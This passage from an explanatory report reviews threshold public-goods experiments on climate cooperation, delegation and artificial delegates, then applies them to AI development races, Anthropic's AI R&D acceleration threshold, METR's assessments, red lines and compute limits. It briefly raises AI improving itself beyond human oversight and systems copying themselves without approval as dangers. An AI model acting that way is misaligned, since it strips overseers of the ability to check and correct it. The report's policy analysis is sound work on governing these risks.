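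*Climate change* (Ghidoni, Calzolari and Casari, 2017) compared the same data on immediate damage with a version in which damage came two rounds late and did not accumulate. Emissions were lower with the delay, averaging 7.9 units, but again rose steadily during the game. Some players reacted to the damage they suffered rather than to others' emissions, although they could see both, and this may have slowed their response. The delay lasted only minutes and everyone was paid the same day, so the experiment tested the effect of slow feedback, not impatience.

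*Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2015) combined lasting damage with overlapping generations of players. According to Calzolari and colleagues, cooperation was harder to sustain than when the same players remained throughout, because players had less to gain from restraint and were less sure what others would do.

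### From an hour to several decades

All four generations in Lohse and Waichman's experiment took part in the same session, which lasted 25 to 40 minutes. Their groups still failed to provide for one another, so such failures do not require a long delay. Short games can also show which rules make failure less likely when other people receive the benefits. The stakes were small, with a bonus of at most $1 in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, but 68 percent of players were also moderate in the German laboratory, where they had €10 to divide.

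Some researchers add a real delay. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next generation was a group that took part about a week later. But researchers can learn little about delays of decades from even a seven-week delay. Suppose people value a reward 1 percent less for every seven weeks they wait. An experiment with ten groups per treatment could not detect so small an effect, yet at a constant rate, a reward 50 years away would keep only about 2 percent of its value. Nobody knows whether the rate is constant, so researchers cannot calculate the effect of a long delay from a short one.

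Players in these games help anonymous strangers. Outside the lab, people may be more generous because future generations include their own descendants. On the other hand, as Hauser and colleagues note, future people will probably be richer and may have better technology, which gives the present generation an excuse to do less. Political institutions also have to last. A real electorate can repeal a rule, but no generation of players in the voting experiment could repeal the one the researchers had chosen.

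## Representatives, teams and real negotiators

In almost all the experiments described so far, players decided for themselves and kept what they earned. A negotiator decides for a whole country, usually as part of a team, and answers to people at home who may want a different result. Experiments suggest that representatives give less than people who play for themselves, at least when the people they represent are watching. Teams give at least as much as individuals and spend less on punishing one another.

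### Elected representatives

In 2016, Milinski and colleagues ran the collective-risk game with 630 students from five German universities. In the main treatment, 18 players formed six "countries" of three, and one member represented each country. The representative controlled the country's combined €120 and gave €0, €6 or €12 in each of ten rounds. If the six representatives together gave €360, the members of each country divided what their representative had kept. Otherwise, everyone had a 90 percent chance of losing that money. In two other treatments, groups of 6 and groups of 18 played the same game without representatives. Each treatment had 15 groups, and each group played three games.

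The computer chose the representatives for the first game at random. After the first and second games, the members of each country voted on whether to keep or replace their representative. In most groups, they first wrote short promises about what they would do if elected.

| Groups that reached the target, of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six players | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen players | 5 | 7 | 7 |
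| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Nobody had won an election before the first game, so the representatives differed from the six individual players mainly in acting for two other people who were watching. The representatives gave significantly less than the individuals in that game (p = 0.019), although the difference between 5 and 9 successes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). They also gave less over all three games. However, the alternative to six representatives may be 18 people who each decide for themselves, and groups of 18 did no better than the representatives.

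Voters tended to reward representatives who gave little. Those who won re-election after the first game had given less in it than those who lost (p = 0.01). After the second game, this difference was no longer significant, but players who promised to give less than others won more than their share of the elections. Players mostly voted for candidates whose promises were like their own. Those who made selfish promises cast 71 percent of their votes for candidates who also made selfish promises, and those who made fair promises cast 79 percent of theirs for those who made fair promises. Some of these votes may have been for themselves.

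As in the Nottingham experiment, Milinski and colleagues call players who gave less than a fair share extortioners. The term comes from the theory of repeated games, where an extortionate player responds to what the others give but always gives less than they do. Suppose one of six players gives half of what the other five gave on average in the previous round. If the others stop giving, so does the extortioner, and all six will probably lose everything. To reach €120, the other five must give about €21.80 each, which leaves them with €18.20, while the extortioner gives €10.90 and keeps €29.10. The five still do much better than if nobody gave. Milinski and colleagues prove that a player with such a strategy never earns less than the others' average, and that the others do best as a group by reaching the target.

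The evidence that students played this way is indirect. If a group reaches the target despite a low giver, someone else must have given more than a fair share, so reaching the target does not alone show that the low giver caused the extra generosity. Stronger evidence is that fair players gave more from one game to the next while low givers hardly changed, although fair players may have learned from earlier failures. Low givers were clearly consistent, as 34 of the 42 selfish representatives who won re-election were selfish again in the next game.

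Milinski and colleagues conclude that extortion helps to prevent dangerous climate change because extortioners persuade fair players to give more. But they compare extortioners with hypothetical selfish players who lack this influence, and no treatment included such players. The treatment with the highest share of selfish decision-makers raised the least money relative to its target.

### Pressure from teammates

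Representatives may give little because they want to win the next election, but they also give little when there is no next election. İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, tested this with 224 students at Sogang University in South Korea. Four decision-makers had 120 laboratory dollars each and needed to give 240 in total. If they fell short, they faced a 55, 75 or 95 percent chance of losing nine-tenths of what they had left. In three of the six rounds, the threshold was equally likely to be 190 or 290.

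In one treatment, the four decision-makers played for themselves. In the other two, each was the elected delegate of a team of three that shared the earnings equally. Some delegates decided in a separate room. Others sat in front of their two teammates, each of whom sent a note suggesting how much to give. Teammates could not replace their delegate or see the decision until the session ended, so a delegate who cared only about money had no reason to play differently from someone playing alone.

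Groups of delegates in a separate room gave about 17 dollars less than groups of individuals, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups of delegates who sat with their teammates gave about 51 dollars less, more than a fifth of the known threshold. These delegates were influenced most by the more reluctant teammate. Their decisions were closer to the lower suggestion 55 percent of the time and to the higher one 21 percent of the time. When at least one teammate suggested giving nothing, the delegate gave nothing in 63 of 93 cases.

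The teammates were no more selfish in this treatment, since they suggested about as much as teammates whose opinions never reached their delegate. But following the lower of two suggestions can reduce giving even if most people favour cooperation. Suppose each teammate independently has a 70 percent chance of suggesting 60 dollars and a 30 percent chance of suggesting nothing. The average suggestion is 42 dollars, but the lower of the two suggestions is about 29 dollars on average.

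İriş and colleagues suggest that delegates fear they would regret wasting their teammates' money after one of them had advised against it. Delegates may also expect the other delegates to receive low suggestions and follow them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, or separate the effect of the notes from the effect of having teammates in the room. It also had only eight groups per treatment, although the drop was already significant in the first round.

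Delegation can work well when there is only one delegate. İriş and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon in which nine players elected one person to set everyone's contribution. Most groups elected someone generous, who then made everyone give the maximum. Countries send separate representatives, who can free-ride on one another in a way that a single delegate cannot.

### When teams decide

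Governments often make decisions in teams. In most of the games researchers had studied, teams came closer than individuals to the selfish behaviour that theory predicts. Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *Teams Punish Less*, therefore expected teams to give less than individuals in a public goods game, but found that they gave more.

In an experiment in Mannheim, 280 students played a public goods game in groups of either four individuals or four teams of three. Each individual or team received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each player in the group. Team members proposed contributions until two of them agreed, or all three in the unanimity version. After ten rounds, they played ten more in which a player could also pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player.

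| Average per round | Individuals | Majority teams | Unanimity teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift without punishment | 7.6 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Gift with punishment possible | 14.9 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Tokens spent on punishment | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Earnings with punishment possible | 24.5 | 26.6 | 27.3 |

The evidence that teams give more is weak, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The journal version, *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment* (2018), claims only that unanimity teams gave slightly more than individuals when there was no punishment. These teams also spent significantly less on punishment. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so spending half as much accounts for most of the difference in earnings between teams and individuals. That difference could be due to chance.

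Auerswald and colleagues suggest that having to agree stops members who are extremely eager to punish from getting their way. Unanimity teams were less likely than individuals to punish players who had cooperated. The need to impress teammates may also explain the slightly larger gifts. Players' first proposals to their team averaged 12.3 tokens, compared with 9.3 in an earlier decision they made alone.

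Teams may lose their advantage if those who are punished can retaliate. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, allowed retaliation and found that punishment had only modest effects, whether individuals or teams of three made the decisions.

### Negotiators and policy elites

Professional negotiators might be tougher than students because the job attracts or rewards selfish people. Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2010), in *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators*, tested this by measuring how much people involved in climate policy dislike inequality. According to the 2007 working paper, *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations*, they invited 1,480 people, of whom 116 took part online. About three-quarters worked for national governments, and 71 percent had attended United Nations climate meetings.

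The participants chose between ways of dividing money with a stranger. For example, they could take $200 and leave the stranger nothing, or take a smaller amount and have the stranger receive the same. Dannenberg and colleagues then drew ten participants at random and paid them an average of $98 each, based on these choices.

The choices measure the two parameters in the model of inequality aversion that Kosfeld and colleagues used: *α*, the dislike of being behind, and *β*, the dislike of being ahead. The policy participants had an average *α* of 0.37 and an average *β* of 0.59, compared with 0.09 and 0.36 among 369 students in a nearly identical experiment. A person with a *β* of 0.59 would rather both people receive $83 than take $200 and leave the other with nothing. The average student would give up the $200 only if both received about $129.

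In Kosfeld and colleagues' game, a lone outsider would give at the lower return if their *β* were above 0.6. The average policy participant's *β* is almost that high, while the average student's is far lower. More than 60 percent of the policy participants whose answers fitted the model had an *α* of zero, well below the 0.48 needed to veto a three-member organisation. Most of them would therefore tolerate a free rider, as most students did, while a minority might block the agreement.

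These comparisons call for caution because only 8 percent of those invited took part, and only 50 of the 116 gave answers that fitted the model in both sets of choices. Officials with a one-in-eleven chance of being paid may also find it easier to be generous than students do.

Dannenberg and colleagues measured only fairness between two individuals and found no significant differences between regions. They conclude that countries disagree about climate policy more because of national interests than because of different ideas of fairness. That is plausible, but they did not measure national interests. Negotiators' statements about fairness are not a reliable guide either. In a survey of people involved in climate policy, Lange, Löschel and Vogt found that respondents were more likely to give flattering reasons for their own region's fairness arguments than for those of other regions.

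Bargaining experiments also suggest that experienced policymakers are not simply selfish. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) conclude that the success of global agreements will depend partly on whether countries see them as fair. According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all*, diplomats in the study were more likely than the general population to reject low offers, even against their own interest. They also made fairer offers to one another, apparently because they expected other diplomats to reject low ones.

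Personal traits may also affect which agreements policymakers support. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues studied people with key roles in negotiating and ratifying treaties. They found that the more patient ones tended to prefer treaties with more countries.

### What student experiments can tell us about states

A common objection to these experiments is that students playing for small sums tell us little about states. The available evidence suggests that real negotiators are less selfish than students, contrary to one version of this objection. But a stronger dislike of inequality does not necessarily make agreement easier, since it can also lead to vetoes.

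Another version of the objection, that states act through representatives, is more persuasive. Success rates among individuals probably overstate what watched representatives would achieve. Yet representatives respond to at least some incentives much as individuals do. In İriş and colleagues' experiment, both groups increased their contributions by similar amounts as the loss became more likely. However, an uncertain threshold clearly reduced contributions only among representatives who sat with their teammates. If that result holds in larger samples, experiments with individuals may understate how much an uncertain threshold harms negotiations.

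The objection about small sums remains largely unanswered. Even the $98 that the average winner received in the negotiators' experiment is trivial compared with the cost of a treaty. That experiment also tested how people divide money rather than whether they can avert a shared loss. In a direct test, experienced negotiators would play Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game with known and unknown thresholds. Until someone runs that test, the case for applying the results to states depends mainly on whether states face similar incentives.

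### Artificial delegates

People can also delegate their decisions to a computer program. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), participants had programs play the six-player game for them, with a 90 percent risk of loss. Some participants chose from five programs. Three gave the same amount every round, one gave only when the others had recently given enough, and one gave only when the others had not given more than their share. Other participants set their program's rules themselves. Nobody could change a program once the game started.

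| Players in each group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six programs chosen from a list | 13 of 15 |
| Six programs with rules set by participants | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that programs help because they commit people to a plan, whereas a person who feels betrayed may stop giving. But 20 of 23 groups of programs succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The groups of people also came from the earlier Brussels experiment on uncertain deadlines.

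Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. People in mixed groups also tended to think badly of the programs. In the groups that failed, 12 of 15 people believed that humans had given more, although the programs had given very slightly more.

A larger experiment had a less favourable result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested 460 people online in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of loss. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups of programs reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 groups of people. The programs did significantly worse than people when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, but not when they could give only 0, 2 or 4.

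The programs' contributions were imprecise rather than selfish. In the version with three possible amounts, groups of programs gave an average of 92 units in the first game and 80 in an unexpected second game, after their owners had revised the rules. But totals varied widely between groups, and an average equal to the target can leave about half the groups below it. People who play for themselves can see near the end how much is missing and add it, whereas a program can do so only if its rules allow for it.

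Delegating seemed to make people less discouraged by failure. People whose programs had missed the target gave much more in the second game, while groups of people that had missed it tended to give less. There were only seven such groups of people, however. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the smaller groups, lower risk and wider choice of amounts may explain why their results differ from the 2022 results.

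All these programs followed a few fixed rules. A delegate based on a large language model could change its approach during the game, which might help it make up a shortfall but would weaken the commitment that a fixed program provides. Games between language models could help researchers predict how such delegates will behave, but they would not be evidence about people, because a model's choices depend on its training and instructions, and it has no money of its own to lose.

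## When the dangerous level of AI capability is unknown

Barrett and Dannenberg designed their chip game with climate treaties in mind, but it also fits a problem facing AI developers if each chip represents a step of progress that a developer gives up. The group's total is then the capability growth that the developers forgo together, and the threshold is how much they must forgo to keep AI below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe. A developer that holds back loses revenue and influence, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention the spread of AI as an example of a collective-risk dilemma, along with climate change and pandemics.

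The amount of restraint needed depends on two things that nobody knows:

restraint needed = capability without restraint − dangerous level

Suppose, as an invented example, that an index of AI capability used to rise by 10 points a year and that danger begins 20 points above today's level. If progress now runs at 1.1 times its old pace, the index will rise by 22 points in two years, so developers must forgo 2 points to stay out of danger. If it runs at 2.9 times the old pace, the index will rise by 58 points and they must forgo 38. Uncertainty about the pace of progress therefore widens the range of restraint that might be needed, even if everyone agrees where danger begins. If danger could also begin anywhere from 10 to 30 points above today's level, the restraint needed could be anything from nothing to 48 points.

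### One developer can cross the line alone

Contributions in the chip game add up, so players who give more can make up for one who gives too little. The danger from AI may instead depend mainly on the most capable system anywhere. If nine developers stop at a safe level and a tenth carries on, the tenth can cause the catastrophe alone. This makes restraint a weakest-link problem, like maintaining a sea wall. Laboratory groups handled that problem fairly well when they could form binding organisations, but their members gained nothing by making less effort than the others. An AI developer can gain by carrying on while its rivals stop, because it can take their customers.

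Restraint by different AI developers adds up to some extent. Developers learn from one another's publications and products, so when the leader slows down, its rivals have less to copy. But a developer far behind the leader contributes almost nothing by stopping.

The private gains from being ahead seem to be a strong incentive not to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for the public share offering of Anthropic, a leading AI company, as showing that the company will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast this appeal with an outside estimate that Anthropic is improving its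 models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate does not show that Anthropic broke a promise, since most of the year it covers came before the appeal. A prisoners' dilemma could produce both the appeal and the acceleration, because a player can sincerely want everyone to stop and still do best by continuing.

Restraint in AI development is also hard to observe. In the chip game, everyone learned exactly what everyone else had given, but outsiders can see what happens inside an AI company only if it lets them in, and even then it may limit what they can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other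 developers move faster. Developers may therefore face a conflict that no player in the laboratory faced, because proving their restraint could help their rivals advance.

The players also knew that a threshold existed, because the experimenters had told them. AI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe becomes likely at any particular level of capability, and some expect risks to grow gradually or to depend on how people use the technology. Fernández Domingos and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that people create because they benefit from a confused public. AI companies have reasons to create the second kind, either by playing down the danger to avoid regulation or by exaggerating it to make their products seem powerful.

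Capability growth also has benefits that the chips did not represent. Each chip a player contributed earned every player €0.05 even if the group missed the threshold, whereas forgoing progress in AI may deprive other people of better medicines or cheaper services. Barrett and Dannenberg assumed a loss so large that the group as a whole would always want complete safety. People who doubt the danger or expect large benefits from AI may not accept that assumption.

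### Models of AI races

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a technology race in which each actor divides its effort between performance and safety. Better performance raises an actor's chance of winning, and neglecting safety raises the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

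In the model, information about rivals can reduce or increase the danger. Competitors who learn that they are far apart have less reason to take risks, because the follower has little chance of catching up. Competitors who learn that they are close may cut back on safety to get ahead. The model includes uncertainty about rivals' capabilities but not about which level of capability is dangerous, so it does not predict what would happen if developers knew one another's progress but not the dangerous level.

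No published experiment seems to have had paid players race towards a danger whose position they do not know. Economists have run patent races in the laboratory, but a reckless winner in those games does not ruin the other players. In role-playing exercises such as Intelligence Rising, people act as AI companies and governments, but the organisers do not pay them according to the result or compare groups that differ in a single rule. Any prediction about such races based on the threshold experiments is therefore an inference from a different game.

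### How large the loss would have to be

In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, players would have had to face a loss of €95 to cooperate across a range of 100 chips, but they faced a loss of only €15. The collapse of cooperation therefore does not imply that cooperation on AI must collapse, because developers could lose far more in a catastrophe than they would gain by continuing.

The same reasoning applies if one developer can cross the line alone. Suppose all developers have stopped at the highest level they know to be safe, and danger begins somewhere in the next 100 steps, with equal odds for each. A developer that takes one more step adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. It has a selfish reason to hold back if

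chance that the danger is real × chance that the others hold back × loss ÷ width of the range ≥ net gain from one more step

The chance that the others hold back matters because the developer's restraint achieves nothing if a rival takes the step anyway. The next table illustrates this with the experiment's net gain of €0.95 per step and a range of 100 steps. It is not an estimate for AI.

| Chance that the danger is real | Loss needed if the others will certainly hold back | Loss needed if there is an even chance that they will |
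|---|---|---|
| 100% | €95 | €190 |
| 50% | €190 | €380 |
| 10% | €950 | €1,900 |
| 1% | €9,500 | €19,000 |

A person who thinks that an AI catastrophe could kill everyone might put the loss far above any of these amounts relative to the commercial gain, and would then have a selfish reason for restraint even if the range of possible dangerous levels were very wide. But for someone who gives the danger a 1 percent chance, the loss must be a hundred times larger to provide the same reason as for someone who is certain of it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no visible harm in the 2012 experiment, but the average loss there stayed at €15, whereas doubt about whether the danger is real lowers the average loss.

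Disagreement among developers makes this worse, since the developer most sceptical of the danger can cross the line for everyone. If the loss is €1,000 and the others are certain to hold back, a developer that puts the chance of danger at 10 percent expects each further step to cost it €1, slightly more than it gains. A developer that puts the chance at 5 percent expects each step to cost it €0.50, so it continues. If each of ten developers independently has a 10 percent chance of being that sceptical, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them is.

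The gain from continuing may also be much larger than in the laboratory. Tripling it would triple every loss in the table. In a race, the gain may depend on what rivals do, because taking the lead is easiest when they have stopped.

The formula also assumes that everyone knows some level to be safe and that every possible threshold is equally likely, and both assumptions favour cooperation. Developers do not know how likely each threshold is, and laboratory groups contributed somewhat less when they did not know this. Even a very large loss would only turn the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, in which each developer would hold back only if it trusted the others to do the same.

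### How uncertain the line is now

Companies have no agreed way to measure how close AI is to causing a catastrophe, so they watch for earlier signs. One sign is AI speeding up AI research, because systems that improve their successors could advance faster than people can check them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must not let AI improve itself in this way without human oversight.

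Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks range widely, from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that tests understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress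 look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The cause of the acceleration is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower in work that is harder to score.

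People who knew of this evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold, but told investors on 10 November that the company had met it. Anthropic based the second statement on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models.

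Zinner points out that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall research. But Anthropic defined this threshold itself and could check it against its own data. The level at which AI becomes catastrophic has no such definition, and nobody has data from beyond it. Meeting Anthropic's threshold is a warning about the speed of progress, but it does not show how far away the catastrophic level is.

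The warning could also come late. Cotra reasons that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, training methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before, because the rest of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up in the same way. If those improvements depend about equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the increase in improvements. She thinks they may be working about ten times as fast by now, because easy discoveries run out. If faster progress keeps speeding up further progress, developers might have only months between a clear warning and a much more dangerous system. This argument depends heavily on the doubling, and the speed-up in researchers' work would be far smaller if progress were 1.4 times as fast.

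Outsiders could once estimate capability more simply from computing power, but this method has become less reliable. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who relied on such estimates to judge the company's progress would have misunderstood how it was making that progress.

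### Better measurement

In the chip game, cooperation recovered only when the range of possible thresholds was very narrow, and METR's range for the pace of progress at a single company shows how hard it is to be that precise, even with inside access. But measurement can also help by establishing whether the danger is real. In the formula, if a developer's estimate of the chance that the danger is real rises from 10 to 50 percent, the effect is the same as narrowing the range of thresholds from 100 steps to 20. This is an inference from the payoffs, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of evidence.

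Developers have begun to offer some of the necessary data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessors'. Such reports would make restraint easier to observe, and a developer has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing so.

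There is some evidence that people value this kind of knowledge. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Van Driessche and colleagues in which players of a public goods game could pay to learn unknown odds. The players paid in more than half of their decisions.

However, Anthropic's proposed measurements track speed and oversight, and a developer could know both precisely without knowing how far it is from a catastrophe threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg make a similar point about climate warnings, which can be false, miss the threshold or come when little time remains to act. Publishing progress might also intensify the competition, if Emery-Xu, Park and Trager are right that rivals take more risks when they learn that the race is close. Reports on oversight are less likely to cause this problem than reports on capability, because rivals learn less from them about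 who is winning.

### An agreed line

Without a clear natural threshold, developers could agree on one of their own. It would have to be low enough to leave a margin of safety and clear enough for everyone to see who has crossed it, but it would not have to match the true danger level exactly.

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI. The organisers' examples include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Kaplan describes a different proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in which each company would adopt common limits on its models' capabilities and would not pass a limit until it had reached a certain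 milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit can rise as knowledge improves, which may make it easier for companies to accept than a permanent ban.

Laboratory experiments give some support for naming a specific limit. Brown and Kroll's groups contributed more when they had a target number than when they faced an unknown threshold with identical incentives. But in the chip game with thresholds between 140 and 160, agreeing on a number did not make players keep to it.

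Players have a much stronger reason to keep to an agreed line if crossing it brings a certain penalty. In the game with thresholds between 100 and 200, a player who kept the ten costly chips while everyone else gave everything would gain €8 on average. A guaranteed fine of slightly more than €8 for giving fewer than 20 chips would remove that gain, whereas the catastrophe would have to cost €95 to have the same effect. The fine can be much smaller because the player who gives too little is certain to pay all of it, while keeping one chip adds only a small chance of catastrophe. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, and nobody has tested them with players.

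Choosing what to measure is the hardest part. Pachocki's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. Loss has tracked progress well for years. But Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, so a limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between them. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks. Lorica adds that, according to Anthropic, a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

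Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below its threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One such plan would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less computing power than the planners expected, some of those clusters may be too small for inspectors to monitor.

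Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the most powerful, which may still have needed more computing power. He guesses that one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would now need about 10²⁶. Another threefold improvement would reduce this to about 3 × 10²⁵, far below the legal threshold. Members of an agreement that sets its limit in computing power would therefore have to negotiate lower limits repeatedly as methods improve.

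Red lines based on behaviour do not go out of date in this way, because a ban on systems that copy themselves applies however little computing power they need. But inspectors may not discover a violation until a developer has already built the dangerous system. Combining the two seems more promising, because limits on capability give early warning and bans on behaviour do not depend on any one training method.

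### Penalties on outsiders

Barrett and Dannenberg compare a catastrophe to a punishment that nature imposes for crossing a threshold. When people do not know where the threshold is, this punishment fails to deter them, so they need to create their own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example. In the laboratory, groups that adopted binding trade agreements reached almost full cooperation.

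The obvious trade penalty in AI is to withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them. Companies in a few places, mainly the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominate the supply. In the trade experiments, every player was an equally important trading partner, so an agreement needed several members to reach the tipping point at which outsiders wanted to join. An AI agreement that included all the main chip suppliers might reach that point with far fewer members. This is an inference from the theory, and it depends on the suppliers being willing to give up sales.

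To encourage restraint, a penalty on an outsider has to end when the outsider joins the agreement, and the agreement's members have to accept the same limits themselves. Existing export controls do not work like this. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls may slow Chinese developers, but China cannot regain access by agreeing to limit the capability of its models, so the controls give it no reason to join an agreement. They also give it a reason to develop its own chips, which would weaken any later penalty.

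Penalties can also be costly. In Casari and Tavoni's climate clubs, punishment and retaliation wiped out the gains from greater cooperation, and the largest players lost the least when others punished them. The countries that matter most for AI are also among the largest, and they can retaliate by withholding minerals or market access. A country that regards AI as vital to its security might accept heavy trade losses rather than stop developing it.

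The weakest-link problem limits what even a successful penalty can achieve. A climate treaty with nine of ten countries still prevents most of the emissions it was meant to prevent, but an AI agreement with nine of ten developers may only delay the catastrophe if the tenth can cross the dangerous threshold alone. Denying that developer chips could lengthen the delay, but by less as training becomes more efficient. If it has a tenth of the members' computing power, two threefold improvements in efficiency would cut the time it needs to train a dangerous model by about 90 percent, almost making up for the chips it was denied.
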